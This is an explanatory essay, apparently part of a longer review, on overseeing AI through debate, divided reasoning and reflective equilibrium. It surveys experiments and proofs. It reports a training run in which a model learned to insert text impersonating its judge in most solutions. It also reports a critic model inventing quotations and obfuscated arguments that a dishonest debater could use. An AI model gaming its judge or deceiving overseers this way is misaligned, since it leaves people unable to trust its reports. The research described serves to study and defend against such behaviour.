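The ladder also depends on who does the first round of grading. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* imagined an AI that writes like the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Analytic philosophers would call its work bad philosophy, and a committed phenomenologist would say the same of an AI trained to suit analytic philosophers. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to reward skill whether or not they agree with the conclusions, but concedes that an ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian. In that case, two ladders could produce equally skilled AIs that disagree about ethics, and at most one of them would match the ideal group.

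### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan that does not rely on anyone's taste in philosophy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he proposed to find out which rules of reasoning work by testing them on questions with known answers. The plan has roughly these steps:

1. Write down rules of reasoning in ordinary language, and train AIs to follow them. One rule might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Another might be to ask whether an argument would still seem good if it favoured the other political side.
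2. Score the AIs on questions whose answers people can check.
3. Prefer a small and simple set of rules, because a huge one could just contain the answers.
4. Train an AI to deceive people while it obeys the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
5. Apply the surviving rules to questions that nobody can check.

Shulman has evidence that simple rules can make a large difference. He says about half of the studies in leading scientific journals replicate. Under Registered Reports, a journal accepts a study based on its plan and publishes it whatever the result, and these studies seem to replicate about as often as they should.

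He also explains how answering checkable questions can help with moral ones. People once argued that women should be barred from a profession because they didn't want to enter it, but if that were true, nobody would have needed to bar them. People often base moral claims on predictions about society, and better reasoning can remove the false predictions. The transit dispute might shrink considerably if both sides accepted the same forecast of who would use a new station.

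The plan can't detect a difference that never affects a checkable answer. Imagine two AIs that follow the same rules about evidence and make identical forecasts, but one trusts general moral principles while the other trusts judgments about particular cases. Only the first is willing to leave the poor district without a station. Both get the same score at every step, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog, who also recommends the plan, admits that morality may require the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning. The preference for simple rules helps somewhat, because it excludes rules that treat ethics as a special case for no reason, but trusting principles and trusting cases are both simple rules.

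Shulman would also test the rules on hard questions from the past, such as whether someone with the data available in 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he warns that history offers few independent tests like this. An AI that has learned the right answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about nuclear weapons, so a question about nuclear weapons would not be an independent test. If testers compared a thousand sets of rules on ten independent yes-or-no questions, they should expect about one set to get all ten right by chance.

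### When different methods agree

Another proposal is to use several methods and trust the answers they agree on. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs should converge if they are finding the truth, and that convergence between very different approaches would be evidence that they are. Scientists rely on the same idea when laboratories measure the same quantity with different equipment. Agreement is informative to the extent that the methods would have disagreed if they were wrong.

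AIs that learned from the same human writing might agree because they share a bias. The commenter who imagined the Derrida model found ChatGPT "quite analytic by default". If ten AIs with that background endorse an analytic view of ethics, their agreement may mostly reflect what they read. As in the calculation for the ten papers, a 10% chance of a shared bias that would produce the same agreement limits the odds to 10 to 1, however many AIs agree.

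Tan and colleagues found that using different developers and methods reduces the problem, but they had answer keys to measure it with. On an ethical question, researchers would have to use the models' behaviour elsewhere to estimate how independent they are. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, as with the paraphrase checks, and testers can use it to find questions on which nobody should yet trust an AI.

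### Whether philosophy is special

Dai raised the problem of philosophy again in comments on the debate safety case that Buhl and colleagues wrote at the UK AI Security Institute. He worried that debaters would lead human judges into questions they had never considered. He argued that people deal with unfamiliar questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and fragile. Irving, who had co-written the original paper on debate, broadly shared the concern. He hoped to formalise parts of a subject so that less depends on human judgment, and to have the procedure report uncertainty when a question is too far from the ones people judge well.

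Dai answered that nobody could quickly become confident in such a formalisation, and cited decision theory and Solomonoff induction. Irving thought both had held up over time, as Newtonian physics has. Newtonian physics is wrong at very high speeds, but engineers use it safely because they know where people have tested it. An AI could likewise tell humans that a question lies outside the range where a philosophical theory is reliable, even if they couldn't understand the AI's better theory.

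Dai doubted that anyone can draw those limits in philosophy. Physicists can state the speeds and energies at which they have tested Newton's laws, but no one has a similar scale for ethical questions. Irving accepted that his approach would leave some questions unanswered, and that this is tolerable only if people don't have to answer them. A city can postpone a decision about a tunnel, but someone whose rivals have powerful AIs may have to decide at once.

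A third participant thought Dai was treating two different problems as one. The first is that some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find. These questions are difficult for debate, but they will turn up sooner in technical subjects, and a solution there should work for philosophy too. The second is that ethics and decision theory, in this participant's view, have no ground truth, so people have to deliberate about what they want. Choosing the wrong kind of deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but that has nothing to do with whether debate works.

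This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats all of philosophy as uniquely difficult, but it doesn't remove the discrepancy. The ideal group would reach some conclusion whether or not ethics has a truth beyond human deliberation, so a procedure that is supposed to give the group's answer can still get it wrong. If there is no such truth, no outside fact could reveal the mistake.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* applies Williamson's view of philosophical method to AI. Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic, holds that philosophy is a science in the same broad sense as mathematics, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Philosophy progresses through small contributions from thousands of people, and its methods overlap heavily with those of other fields. If that is right, AIs that can automate the other sciences should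 be able to automate philosophy too.

Dai thinks philosophy and science seem to use different methods, and that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. Mathematics has logic and set theory as a formal account of its reasoning, and science has Solomonoff induction, but philosophy has nothing remotely similar. He admits that these accounts are far from perfect, and his own objections to Solomonoff induction weaken the contrast somewhat, though an imperfect account still gives people something definite to criticise. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* now tentatively concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

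Part of the disagreement may come from the word "philosophy". Logic and physics once belonged to philosophy, and became separate fields when people found dependable ways to study them. If philosophy consists of the questions left over, it will look unusually hard, and we can't tell from the label which questions will stay hard.

Even if Williamson is right about method, philosophical answers could still be hard to test. Mathematicians seldom do experiments, but they can check a proof line by line, and physicists can compare a theory with measurements. An AI that used the same style of reasoning in ethics would not automatically have a similar way to check its answers. If it came to believe that quantum mechanics is false, its electronics would eventually fail, but if it came to believe that poor districts don't matter, its trains could still run on time and give no sign of the mistake.

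## Experiments on debate, divided reasoning and human reflection

Most researchers who test debate choose questions with an answer key. In the early studies, they also hid part of the evidence from the judge, who had to rely on the debaters.

### Judges who have not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story argued before a judge who had not read it and saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. One debater defended the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and the other a wrong one. For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who is assigned to defend the correct answer half of the time and a wrong answer the other half.

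This is one of the few settings in which someone can carry out the target procedure, a careful reading of the whole story with no time limit, which takes less than an hour. The judges started close to 50% on nearly every question and finished with the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Because some questions were ambiguous or faulty, the researchers estimated the best achievable score at about 92.5%. The debaters had quoted only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges came fairly close to a full reader's accuracy with very little of the text.

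The judges still made mistakes that they didn't notice. According to a talk on the project, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions, after the study's participants had worked several hours a week for months. The speaker wondered whether human judges have blind spots that training can't remove, and knew of little research on the question.

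Michael and colleagues classified the errors and found that in 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. This is more hopeful, because a more skilled debater might have used that evidence, but a more skilled opponent would also lie better. The researchers acknowledge that there may be dishonest strategies that no honest debater can answer, and that their students may not have found them. The 84% result is therefore weak evidence about debates between the strongest possible debaters. By the zero-failure bound, even a perfect record in 154 debates would only have put the failure rate below about 2%.

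Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the students as the experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less useful evidence than the students did. It was also poor at misleading judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got language models to debate well on the same collection of stories. They gave each model a tool that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text, and had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and submit the one that another model rated most persuasive.

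| Help the judge received | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also varied how persuasive the models were. The judge was less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because persuasion helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong one. This is evidence for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But picking the best of sixteen arguments applies at most four bits of selection pressure, and training a model to win debates could apply far more.

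Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on the verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. In the transit debate, Alice can point to the line in the budget that covers tunnel maintenance, but she can't quote a passage that settles how much a station in a poor district is worth. The study also used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer and called the question unambiguous. This makes the scoring reliable but excludes the questions on which careful people disagree.

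Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but gave mixed results otherwise. Part of debate's early success apparently came from giving the judge missing information. The council that has to choose a transit design already has both proposals, and its difficulty is in weighing them.

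### Compared with simply trusting the model

An expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time is a weak baseline for debate. A real model is usually right, so it is fairer to compare debate with a judge who accepts whatever the model recommends.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues had found that people who chatted freely with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, longer conversations tended to end in wrong answers. Conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 human turns, and those that ended in a wrong one averaged 5.6. If people had been catching the model's mistakes by questioning it, longer conversations might have produced better answers instead. People did best on these questions when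 they didn't consult the model at all.

The likely explanation is that people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions, and a person knows the answer to one question in five. If the person overrules the model on those and accepts its answer on the rest, the pair scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. That is better than either could do alone, although the person has not evaluated a single argument. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. (On questions about long stories, which nobody could have known in advance, the length of the conversation made no difference.)

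Recchia and colleagues found no benefit in two experiments of their own. In the smaller-scale task, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, and half of them also read a short argument for each side. The model alone scored 75%. People without the arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the model, and people with them scored 73%, not significantly different from it. One-turn arguments are a very weak form of debate, as the researchers say, so the result applies only to simple methods.

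For the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, about as well as if they had accepted every answer without checking.

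Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the model's answer and concluded that the model must be correct. Most people who came across an edge case would likewise search for a problem, fail to find one, and trust the procedure more than before.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a supervision method had helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that chose which side to argue. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) now reports such a result with AI judges. A strong model chose an answer and defended it. In the debate condition, the same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and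 120 visual puzzles, all of which a computer could score.

Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Because they tested only five pairs, the researchers regard this explanation as a hypothesis. If it's correct, developers could test in advance whether debate will help, but only on questions with an answer key, because nobody can otherwise tell whether the critic is better than the judge.

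Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a quick method, but it hardly tests the theoretical case for debate, which relies on a long exchange in which each claim is open to challenge.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies record only whether the judge accepted or rejected a solution, not whether the judge found the actual mistake. Their collection of expert-annotated solutions includes arguments that correctly call a program faulty but blame the wrong part of it. Most experiments would count a judge persuaded by such an argument as correct, but being persuaded in the same way would lead the judge to reject a correct answer when the criticism of it is persuasive.

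### Training against a judge

All these experiments used models that nobody had trained to debate. Training matters because it puts much more pressure on the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. The model plays both roles in the following game:

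1. Alice solves a problem, and the judge sees her written solution but not her private reasoning.
2. Bob writes a criticism of at most 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment.
3. The judge decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. If a fraction r of the verdicts favour Alice, she receives a reward of r and Bob receives 1 − r.

The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results. In the comparison condition, which had no Bob, Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an approving critic, and she did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady, compared with a peak of 72.6% without Bob and 77.3%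 for a model trained on the correct answers.

That is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a judge from a model that is learning to fool it. But in early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every game by writing at length, because long criticisms impressed the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem. They think fooling the judge is the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. The word limit fixed the problem they had noticed, but it also kept Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

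The researchers could tell that the limit worked because every problem had a known answer. On an ethical question, a critic's record of wins would look the same whether it won by being right or by exploiting the judge. They say the most critical open question about their method is whether it transfers to subjects without checkable answers.

### Judges with opinions of their own

The readers of science-fiction stories had no prior opinion about the plot, but people usually have opinions about the questions they most need help with. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the judges in each experiment to begin with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic airliners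 never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim in three turns of up to 100 words each.

Judges chose the right claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. People who heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final debate score is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68% around that score. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its improvement may reflect an unluckily low start.

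After a debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different claim on the same subject, which is a small test of whether people carry a correction over to a new question. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers combined the final judgments of groups of judges by a vote that gave confident people more weight.

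Language models were less consistent as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true or a false general belief, debate barely changed its overall accuracy, from 52.3% to 50.8%, because accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one. Debate may therefore have strengthened whatever the judge already believed, even though it had little effect on average.

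In tests on claims about Covid and climate, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that GPT-4o was much less accurate as a judge when a consultant argued for the wrong answer. Debate was more robust, but its results changed with who spoke first. This change alone shows that some verdicts were wrong, as with the paraphrase checks.

### Reasoning in small pieces

In debate, one person judges a whole exchange, whereas in amplification and meta-execution many people, or copies, do small parts of a task. These two methods work only if the parts fit together without anybody seeing the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested this on people. In one series of experiments, programmers took turns working on a single problem for ten minutes each, and each newcomer had only the code and notes that the others had left.

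Ought's 2020 report *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* came closer to meta-execution. The researchers wrote short structured arguments for both true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound. The researchers then combined the judgments to decide whether to accept the claim. As in the studies of science-fiction stories, the target was easy to run, because anyone could read the review.

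The method distinguished some good arguments from bad ones, because arguments for false claims tended to contain a step that looked implausible even in isolation. But participants often disagreed about whether a given step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Even a low error rate on individual steps can lead people to reject many sound arguments. Suppose people wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, and every step must pass for an argument to be accepted. They would then accept a sound five-step argument 59% of the time and a sound twenty-step argument only 12% of the time. Allowing one rejected step would make them accept more sound arguments, but also false arguments whose only flaw is in that step.

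These results measure the average quality of judgments on simple claims by people who had just learned an unfamiliar task. Better instructions or several judges for each step might improve the judgments considerably. The results can't show what happens when the flaw is in how the steps relate to each other, as when ten papers share an assumption.

### Errors that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people on physics problems, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters. They wanted to learn how a clever dishonest debater would win, and they changed the rules each time one did. Early on, dishonest debaters escaped by changing the meaning of a vague term partway through, so the researchers added a form of cross-examination to pin such terms down. Barnes's 2020 post, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, describes a later problem that they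 could not fix with such rule changes.

An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither debater can find out which. In a debate about physics, for example, the honest debater knows enough to be sure of the right answer, but the dishonest debater presents a long, unfamiliar derivation of a different answer in which each step looks plausible. Debate is supposed to work because the honest debater can lead the judge to the false step, but here the honest debater doesn't know where it is.

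Prime numbers give a small example. Suppose Bob claims that 1,022,117 is prime. Alice knows that it isn't, because a quick calculation called Fermat's test can prove that a number has factors without finding them. Bob offers this argument:

1. If 1,022,117 had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root, which is just under 1,011.
2. There is no factor between 2 and 101.
3. There is no factor between 102 and 202.
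4. The same holds for the next eight ranges of 101 numbers, up to 1,010.
5. So the number is prime.

Nine of the ten claims about ranges are true. The last is false, because 1,022,117 = 1,009 × 1,013. If the judge has time to examine only one range, and Alice has no idea where the factor is, she picks the right range one time in ten. The other nine times, the judge finds the challenged claim true, and Bob appears to have defended himself successfully. Splitting the chosen range into smaller ones doesn't help Alice if that range is wrong, since everything Bob says about it will be true.

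With a number this small, Alice could try every possible factor on a computer in an instant. For a suitably chosen 600-digit number, nobody has a practical way to find a factor on today's computers, while Fermat's test still takes only a moment. Bob doesn't need to know the factor either, so the judge can't expose the error by questioning him, and Bob may not be able to reveal it even by accident.

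Alice could defend her answer by explaining Fermat's test to the judge, but in other subjects she may have no such short proof. Imagine a tunnel budget with 400 entries, each of which looks reasonable. Alice has worked on twenty tunnels and is certain that the total is far too low, but when Bob asks her which entry is wrong, she can't say. A judge who rules against anyone who can't find the flaw will side with Bob. But if the judge distrusts every long argument, honest ones will be rejected too, and debate will be useless for questions that need them. Later protocols are designed so that this tactic doesn't help a debater win, under conditions stated mathematically.

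One convincing counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a lie is always easier to refute than to tell, however well debate does on average. But a few debates that researchers set up to look for problems can't show how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. The scores in the other studies can't show this either, because debates with three turns of 100 words leave little room to hide a mistake among hundreds of steps. Barnes and her colleagues also knew the answers to their physics problems, so they could recognise an obfuscated argument. On a question without a known answer, it would look just like a long correct argument.

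### Whether reflection settles

So far the target has been something fixed, such as the answer a careful reader gives. For ethical questions, the target is the outcome of long reflection, and several studies provide evidence on whether reflection leads people to a stable answer.

For their 2012 paper *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented several pairs of familiar moral puzzles in different orders to more than 300 professional philosophers, and to larger groups of other academics and of people outside academia. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "push" case, someone can stop it only by pushing a person in front of it.

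The order affected people's judgments. For example, people who had just considered pushing someone tended to judge the switch more harshly than people who considered the switch first. Philosophers were about as susceptible as everybody else. Later in the questionnaire they also answered questions about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect, and their answers depended substantially on the order in which they had seen the cases. This is troubling for reflective equilibrium, in which people are supposed to use their principles to correct their judgments. If the order of the cases has shifted both in the same direction, they may fit each other perfectly, and comparing them may not reveal the influence.

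The philosophers' haste does not seem to explain the effects of order and wording. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways to describe it. This did not reduce the effects. They were also no smaller among philosophers who reported being experts on the issue or having had a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

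Suppose 70% of an ideal group would approve of an action after hearing the cases in one order, and 50% after hearing them in the other. The total variation distance between the two outcomes is 0.2, so any procedure that gives the same distribution of answers in both orders must have a discrepancy of at least 0.1 from one of them. If the tolerance is smaller than that, no such procedure can match the target under both orders, and someone has to decide which order counts. Averaging over orders would give a definite target, but the people who define it would have chosen it rather than discovered it.

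The experiments measure shifts in the average of a large group after minutes of thought. They do not show that the shifts would last through a year of discussion with colleagues, and Dai's ideal group would have much longer than that. They also can't show which order leads to the better answer, since there is no record of correct verdicts on trolley problems. And because the researchers chose well-known puzzles, the results are weak evidence about questions that nobody has considered before. People might be less stable on those, but that is a guess.

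### Computer models of reflective equilibrium

A computer can carry reflection through to the end, provided that someone specifies exactly what reflection is. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun did this in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Their model has a small stock of sentences and a list of logical relations between them. A simulated person starts with initial commitments C₀ and looks for a set of commitments C and a theory T that together score well on

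Z = a·(how well T accounts for C) + b·(how simple and systematic T is) + c·(how faithful C is to C₀),

where the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The process repeats two steps. It holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the best score, and then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the best score. It stops when neither step changes anything. This is a formal version of what the city councillor does with principles and judgments about transit.

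Because there are few sentences, a computer can also check every possible combination and find the one with the highest score. Researchers can then compare that combination with the one the stepwise process stops at. The model is a rare case in which the target and the procedure both have exact definitions and researchers can run both.

The two can differ, as a simple example shows. A councillor starts out willing to leave a poor district without a station, and the four available positions have these scores:

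| | Accept a district without a station | Insist on a station |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per passenger decides | 6 | 4 |
| Minimum service first, then cost | 5 | 8 |

With the judgment in the left column fixed, the better principle is cost per passenger, which scores 6 rather than 5. With that principle fixed, the better judgment is to accept the gap in service, which scores 6 rather than 4. The process stops there because changing either the principle or the judgment alone lowers the score. To reach the position that scores 8, the councillor would have to change both at once.

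How often this happens depends on the scores. If the four scores and the starting column were random, the process would reach the best position five times in six. With a hundred principles and a hundred sets of judgments, the process could stop at about fifty positions on average, only one of which would be the best. Real moral views are not random, so these figures are only a baseline.

Andreas Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean used simulations to compare four versions of the full model in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024). The versions differ in how they calculate the score and in whether each step searches all positions or only nearby ones. No version reliably ends at the best position, and the success rate varies with the version and with the weights.

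In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Freivogel found that reflective equilibrium increased agreement between simulated people with different starting points but did not always lead them to the same result. This supports the worry that a definition of the target can leave several answers open. It also counts against the view that any position is acceptable, since many starting positions are given up during the process.

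These simulations can measure how often a stepwise process matches its ideal on many small invented problems. They can also display each failure in full, which no experiment on people can do. But the comparison relies on checking every position, which soon becomes impossible as the number of sentences grows. With seven sentences, each of which a person can accept, reject or leave open, there are at most 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments. With fifty sentences there are about 7 × 10²³. For anything like a real person's moral outlook, a researcher could run the stepwise process but would have no way to find the position it should have reached. Which position is best also depends on the chosen weights. A modeller who gave simplicity more weight could turn a success into a failure without changing any step of the simulated reasoning, and nothing in the model would show which weights are right.

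## Proofs that a short debate agrees with the full argument

A computer can check every position in a moral outlook of seven sentences, but a real dispute involves too many arguments for anyone to check them all. Debate is meant to make checking them all unnecessary, and since 2018 researchers have proved several theorems about when it does.

### The tree and the path

The theorems compare a debate with M, the computation that follows every path through the tree of arguments and counterarguments. Each path ends at a point that a person can judge, and H stands for the judgments people would give at all these points. M combines the judgments by a fixed rule, working from the ends of the paths back to the original question, and the result is M(H). M is only a set of instructions, so it could give different results for judges with different opinions.

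Suppose Alice and Bob take three turns each and have ten possible statements on every turn. The tree then has a million paths, and a person would have to judge each of them to run M in full. Alice's answer to the question q is right, according to M(H), if

∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ ∃a₃ ∀b₃ H(q, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃) = 1.

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement, a second statement that answers Bob's first reply, and a third that answers his second, so that the judge sides with her whatever Bob says, including in his final reply. A debate follows only one of the million paths through the tree. If both sides play perfectly, the side that wins this path also wins the whole tree, so a human needs to judge one path instead of a million.

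### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to prove that debate can in theory settle any question in PSPACE, even with a judge limited to quick calculations. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take an extremely long time. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the same judge could only handle problems whose solutions are easy to check.

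In one example, the debaters argue about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. Say Alice claims there are 78,499 below a million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also state how many lie below 500,000. Her count is then wrong for at least one half of the range, and Bob says which half. She divides that half in the same way, and after 20 divisions they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

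To choose the right half, Bob may have to count the primes himself, which nobody could do if the numbers had 200 digits. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It therefore does not cover obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false step. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as analogies only, because they did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

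### Debaters who have to do the work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited the honest debater to a realistic amount of computation and left the dishonest one unlimited. They proved that if the reasoning behind an answer takes T steps, the honest debater can win using roughly T log T steps. For a million steps of reasoning, that is about twenty times as much work as the reasoning itself. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is.

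One debater sets out all the reasoning, the other can point to a step that looks wrong, and a person judges that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. The person would read only a few sentences, even of a contract hundreds of pages long. The researchers also proved a version of the result for human judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question, and formalised that proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

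These proofs apply only if the honest debater can write out an argument so complete that people could check every step, given enough time. A tunnel engineer who knows from experience that a budget is too low may have no such argument. If the full argument has billions of steps, someone must still write them all, even though a person reads only one or two.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

A later protocol lets the honest side win without finding the flaw or writing everything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, give the debaters different jobs:

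1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly. In the last round, a person's judgment reveals the error. In earlier rounds, she earns points for inconsistencies between Bob's estimates in one round and the next.

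This changes the dispute about whether 1,022,117 is prime. Suppose Alice falsely says it is, and claims that none of ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can say that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor, without having to find it. If Alice can't find it either, she will probably pick a range without a factor, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten, he can say 1% for each part. She earns almost nothing, even though Bob doesn't know where the flaw is.

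Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can do the same to a correct argument. If the number really is prime, he can still give every range a 10% chance of containing a factor, and Alice gains little by showing that one range is clear. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most e of changing from its correct value, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·e. This must hold even if many subclaims change together. When Alice has only an unstable argument, she tends to lose whether or not she is right, so the protocol fails to confirm some true claims but doesn't reward false ones.

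The main result assumes that training has come close enough to an equilibrium of the game, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. It also assumes that the argument is stable, and that Alice knows the correct answers to its subclaims, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions from a distribution μ, where d is the number of steps. Alice then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. If ε is 1%, ρ is 4 and there are five steps, she is right more than 95% of the time, but the stability and knowledge conditions may fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million.

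That is an average-case guarantee, and it gives little help in finding a good Bob. The proof constructs him by a method that repeatedly compares his estimates with the true answers, and the researchers note that nobody can run this method. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists whose computation is not too much larger than Alice's. For q subclaims at each step, the bound on the size of his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

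The proof also assumes that Bob has access to everything Alice can compute. Irving explained in a comment that this roughly corresponds to both debaters being the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't handle. In the same discussion, he explained why Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Almost any argument becomes stable when encoded as a polynomial over a finite field, because a single error then affects a great many values, but the encoding is useless if Alice can't compute those values.

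The main theorem in an early version of the paper contained an error. It defined stability by conditional probabilities, but the proof needed the overall probability of each subclaim. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, joined as authors, and then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee.

### A random check of 99 papers

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob doesn't estimate anything. He checks how easily a few errors could overturn Alice's argument, and then picks a subclaim at random. The procedure is as follows:

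1. Alice answers the question, divides it into q subclaims and answers each of them. By a rule that everyone accepted in advance, her answers must imply her main answer, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
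4. After d steps, a person answers the last subclaim. Alice loses if her answer was different.

The paper's example is a claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The debaters agree that it is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do, but in truth there is no majority. At least one sixth of all the papers must then be ones about which she is lying. Bob draws a paper at random from the two thirds that she named, and his chance of drawing one of the lies is at least

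(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

The sensitivity is the inverse of this chance, so ρ is 4. With exactly 99 papers, Alice names 66, but at most 49 support the claim, so at least 17 of the 66 are lies. Bob's chance is at least 17/66, slightly better than 1/4.

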